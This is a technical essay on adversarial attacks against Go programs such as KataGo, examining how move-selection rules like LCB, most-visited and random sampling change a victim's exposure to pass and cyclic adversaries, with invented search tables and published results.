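In the invented A/B/C position from the earlier sections, an adversary's accuracy depends heavily on how it models the victim. The policy network gave A a probability of 0.74 and B 0.25, the most-visited rule plays A, and the LCB rule plays B. Against an LCB victim, an A-MCTS-S adversary predicts B in a quarter of its passes, while a recursive adversary with the correct rule predicts it nearly always. A recursive adversary that uses the most-visited rule instead hardly ever predicts B, so in this position it is less accurate than A-MCTS-S despite using more compute. If the two rules disagreed on 5% of the victim's moves, a recursive adversary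 with the wrong rule would mispredict at least one move in about 40% of lines containing ten victim moves.

Better prediction of the victim's moves can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues' pass-adversary beats KataGo by getting it to pass too early and lose on the score. It was trained only against victims that didn't search. Against a victim using 8 visits per move, it won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with A-MCTS-R.

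The prediction doesn't have to be exact, however. Wang and colleagues examined five games in which a later adversary, which modelled the victim without search, reached a winning position against KataGo with a million visits per move and then let it escape. When the adversary used A-MCTS-R to simulate the victim's search, it found the right move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated victim visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. A ten-visit simulation can't reproduce the final choice of a million-visit search under any rule, so an adversary could probably benefit from a recursive model even if it gets the victim's rule for choosing the final move wrong.

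### Two traps

Suppose an adversary has set a trap that the victim falls into by playing move A and avoids by playing move B. The table gives two invented outcomes of the victim's search, with values on the usual scale from −1 to +1.

| Trap | Move | Visits | Mean value | Standard deviation | Bound with z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds the refutation | A | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.713 |
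| | B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
| Search misses the refutation | A | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.987 |
| | B | 200 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

In the first trap, A's first 800 results were all 0.95. Then the search found the adversary's strong reply, and the next 200 results were all 0.05. The most-visited rule selects A, and B would need more than 800 further visits to overtake it. The LCB rule selects B, because the strong reply has lowered A's mean and widened the spread of its results. If A is really worth 0.05 and B 0.80, playing B instead of A raises the expected result by 0.75, which could easily decide the game.

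The choice of B is mostly due to its mean value, since the highest-value rule would also play B. The margin for uncertainty only makes the switch happen sooner. With B's figures held fixed, the LCB rule switches from A to B after about 140 poor results, and the highest-value rule after about 160. If the search finds the refutation too late to collect about 140 poor results, all three rules choose A and the trap works. A visit floor above 20% would also rule B out.

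Timbers and colleagues report a real case much like this one. Their adversary for Go kept playing until the board was almost full, then won when both sides passed. The victim, their own copy of AlphaZero, had a policy network that gave passing a very low probability, so the search explored it only near the end of the game, and the value network then rated it as a certain win. With enough search, the pass's estimated value fell to reflect that it was a bad move, in one instance to 0.23, apparently on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. By then the pass had so many visits that the victim played it anyway.

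An LCB rule might have saved that game, but Timbers and colleagues don't report the other moves' visit counts and values. If every alternative was worse than 0.23 or had fewer visits than the rule's minimum, the rule would have made no difference. The MCTS-Solver of Winands and colleagues would have been a more direct remedy. Two passes in a row end the game, so the search could have proved that the pass loses as soon as it tried a second pass in reply.

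In the second trap, the value network misevaluates the whole line after A. All 1,000 results are close to 0.99, and both rules play A. Making the LCB rule more cautious doesn't help, because A has the higher mean and the smaller standard error, so its bound is higher for every value of z. If A loses, its mean is off by 1.99, more than 3,000 times its calculated standard error, because all the results share the network's error.

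The attacks on KataGo mostly look like this second trap. Wang and colleagues' strongest adversary, the cyclic-adversary, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo's developer suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties, the empty points that keep a group alive, several times over as information travels around the loop. If so, the network would rate the ring as safe in many successive positions, and the search would return a high mean value with a small spread.

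The LCB rule would react quickly if the search got past the error. Suppose that after A's 1,000 good results the program begins to find lines that lose outright, each worth −1. The LCB rule switches to B after seven of these results and the highest-value rule after 11, while under the most-visited rule B still needs more than 800 extra visits. But those seven results are hard to get because the network rates the losing positions as wins.

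### Whether an old adversary survives a new rule

An adversary trained against the most-visited rule might need retraining to succeed against the LCB rule. This is a hypothesis, because no one seems to have published results for the same adversary against two copies of a victim that differ only in whether they use LCB. However, Wang and colleagues tested another change to the final choice.

To stop the pass-adversary, Wang and colleagues altered KataGo so that after each search it sets the probability of passing to zero, unless it has no other legal move or its only other moves are inside territory that the opponent can't take. They didn't change the network or the search. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They consider the altered program about as strong as the original, though it won only 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits per move, which suggests a loss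 of about 27 Elo.

The ban on passing also created a new weakness. In Go, a seki is a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, but the altered program has to play into the standoff and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the altered program. It learned to set up these positions consistently, but it lost to the original KataGo.

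Both of those attacks depended on the final choice, and neither worked after it changed. The cyclic-adversary also trained against the altered program, but it won more than 95% of its games against both the original and altered versions at 4,096 visits. Its attack relies on the network's misjudgement, which the ban on passing does not correct. For the same reason, this kind of attack should still work after a switch to the LCB rule.

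The attack does not depend on predicting the victim's exact moves. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the cyclic strategy from game records and used it by hand to beat KataGo and Leela Zero. A person playing this way does not consult a copy of the victim's search, so a slightly different rule for choosing between closely rated moves is unlikely to hinder the attack.

If a new rule stops an adversary, retraining the adversary may restore the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, started with a version of KataGo that had trained on cyclic positions and never lost to the original cyclic-adversary. Further training brought the adversary's win rate back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. Changing only the final rule alters far fewer moves than that defence, which changed the network itself, and would probably take less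 compute to overcome.

An adversary could adapt to the LCB rule by hiding the refutation deeper in the search tree, which would turn the first kind of trap into the second. Wang and colleagues found signs of similar adaptation to longer searches. In a sample of games against victims with less search, the last move that could have saved the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. The average rose to 8.4 moves when a more fully trained adversary beat KataGo with 10 million visits per move.

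### Making the sound move look uncertain

An attacker might also turn the LCB rule's caution against it. The victim's best move in a position may lead to a fight with widely varying results, while a trap lies at the end of a quiet line. In this invented example, A is sound and B is the trap:

| Move | Visits | Mean value | Standard deviation | Bound with z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.737 |
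| B | 300 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.761 |

The most-visited and highest-value rules both play A. The LCB rule plays B, because A's margin is about seven times as wide as B's. If the mean values are right, B is worse by only 0.03, and an attacker would need the victim to make many such mistakes to win. But if the network's evaluations are wrong for every position after B, the victim may lose the game at once.

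More search reduces this risk, as long as the sound move keeps its higher mean. With four times as many visits to each move and the same means and deviations, A's bound would be 0.768 and B's 0.766, so the LCB rule would play A. A smaller z also reduces the risk, but the rule then reacts more slowly in the first kind of trap.

This argument is also an untested hypothesis. Adversaries can create unstable positions. Partway through its training, the cyclic-adversary surrounded its target with stones that the victim could capture on the next move and with kos, which are fights over a single point that the players can retake in turn. In some games the victim's estimate of its winning chances swung wildly, in one case during a ko fight. But those swings occurred between turns, so they don't show how widely the results for a single move varied within one search. Wang and colleagues attribute the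 losses to the victim's failure to notice that its group was in danger, not to a preference for quiet moves.

A researcher could settle the question by applying both rules to the same saved searches, as suggested earlier for endgame puzzles. The searches would come from the last positions where the victim could still have saved games that it lost. An adversary trained against an LCB victim would make the test better, since training against the most-visited rule would not reward this trick.

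### Random choices as a defence

A program could choose its moves partly at random to be less predictable to an attacker, but in Go this helps only when the program would otherwise have chosen the wrong move. Go players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player can settle on one move in each position and gains nothing by concealing it. Randomness is more useful in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it. Picking each option at random with equal probability reduces that player's exploitability to zero.

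In both traps in the first table, choosing a move at random in proportion to visits plays A 83% of the time and B, the saving move, 17%. This is worse than LCB in the first trap, where LCB always plays B, and better in the second, where LCB always plays A. If the second trap stayed open for five turns with the same odds, the victim would escape in about 60% of games. A cyclic attack can take more than 100 moves to complete, so a victim may well have several chances. But when a program evaluates its position as a near-certain win, nothing in the search steers a sixth of the visits to the saving move. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also reduces the chance of playing B to about 4% per turn.

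This protection also weakens the program's play in every ordinary position. If 1% of the visits go to losing moves each turn, a program that draws in proportion to visits will play at least one such move in about two thirds of games of 110 moves, so an attacker could simply wait for one.

Unpredictable play can still be easy to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a player that chose uniformly at random in a simplified form of two-player no-limit poker. The adversary achieved 99% of the gain available to a perfect opponent, even though the player's next action was impossible to predict. An adversary can plan against the probabilities of a player's moves without predicting the next one, and A-MCTS-S already does this by sampling from them.

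Even in games that call for random play, a program must choose its moves with the right probabilities. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) studies games in which both players move at the same time. Searches for such games often try random moves at a fixed rate to learn faster. If the program leaves this exploration in the strategy it finally plays, its choices become noisier. The exploration also distorts the search's model of a good opponent and adds noise to the values that pass up the tree. All three effects raise exploitability, and removing the exploration brought a large benefit in the paper's experiments. Temperature in a Go program is noise of this kind, because nobody calculates it to make the program harder to exploit.

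A program can also be cautious during the search, before the final choice. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes a tree search that gives every position its worst-case value over a specified range of possible rewards and transitions. Whether this would help in Go depends on the range. The rules of Go are certain, so the uncertainty is in the network's evaluations. If the program lowered all of them by the same amount, from its own perspective, it would rank the moves in the same order and play as before. To avoid a cyclic trap, it would have to allow for a larger error in cyclic positions than elsewhere, so it would need to recognise those positions first.

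An early version of KataGo resisted some attacks through a different sort of caution. As the cyclic-adversary trained against later networks, its win rate against this weak network fell. Wang and colleagues' Go expert suspected that the weak network hadn't detected the danger. When far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. The LCB rule doesn't produce this behavior, because it prefers moves with consistent evaluations whether or not they protect anything. A program that is winning easily could give up a few points for safety and still win, but a rule for doing so would have to identify which groups might need protection.

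Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it, which would remove the attacker's main advantage, a frozen victim. Switching at random between final rules from game to game would be a simple way to approximate this. It would disrupt attacks that rely on one particular rule, but an adversary that exploits a blind spot in the network could still win under all of them.
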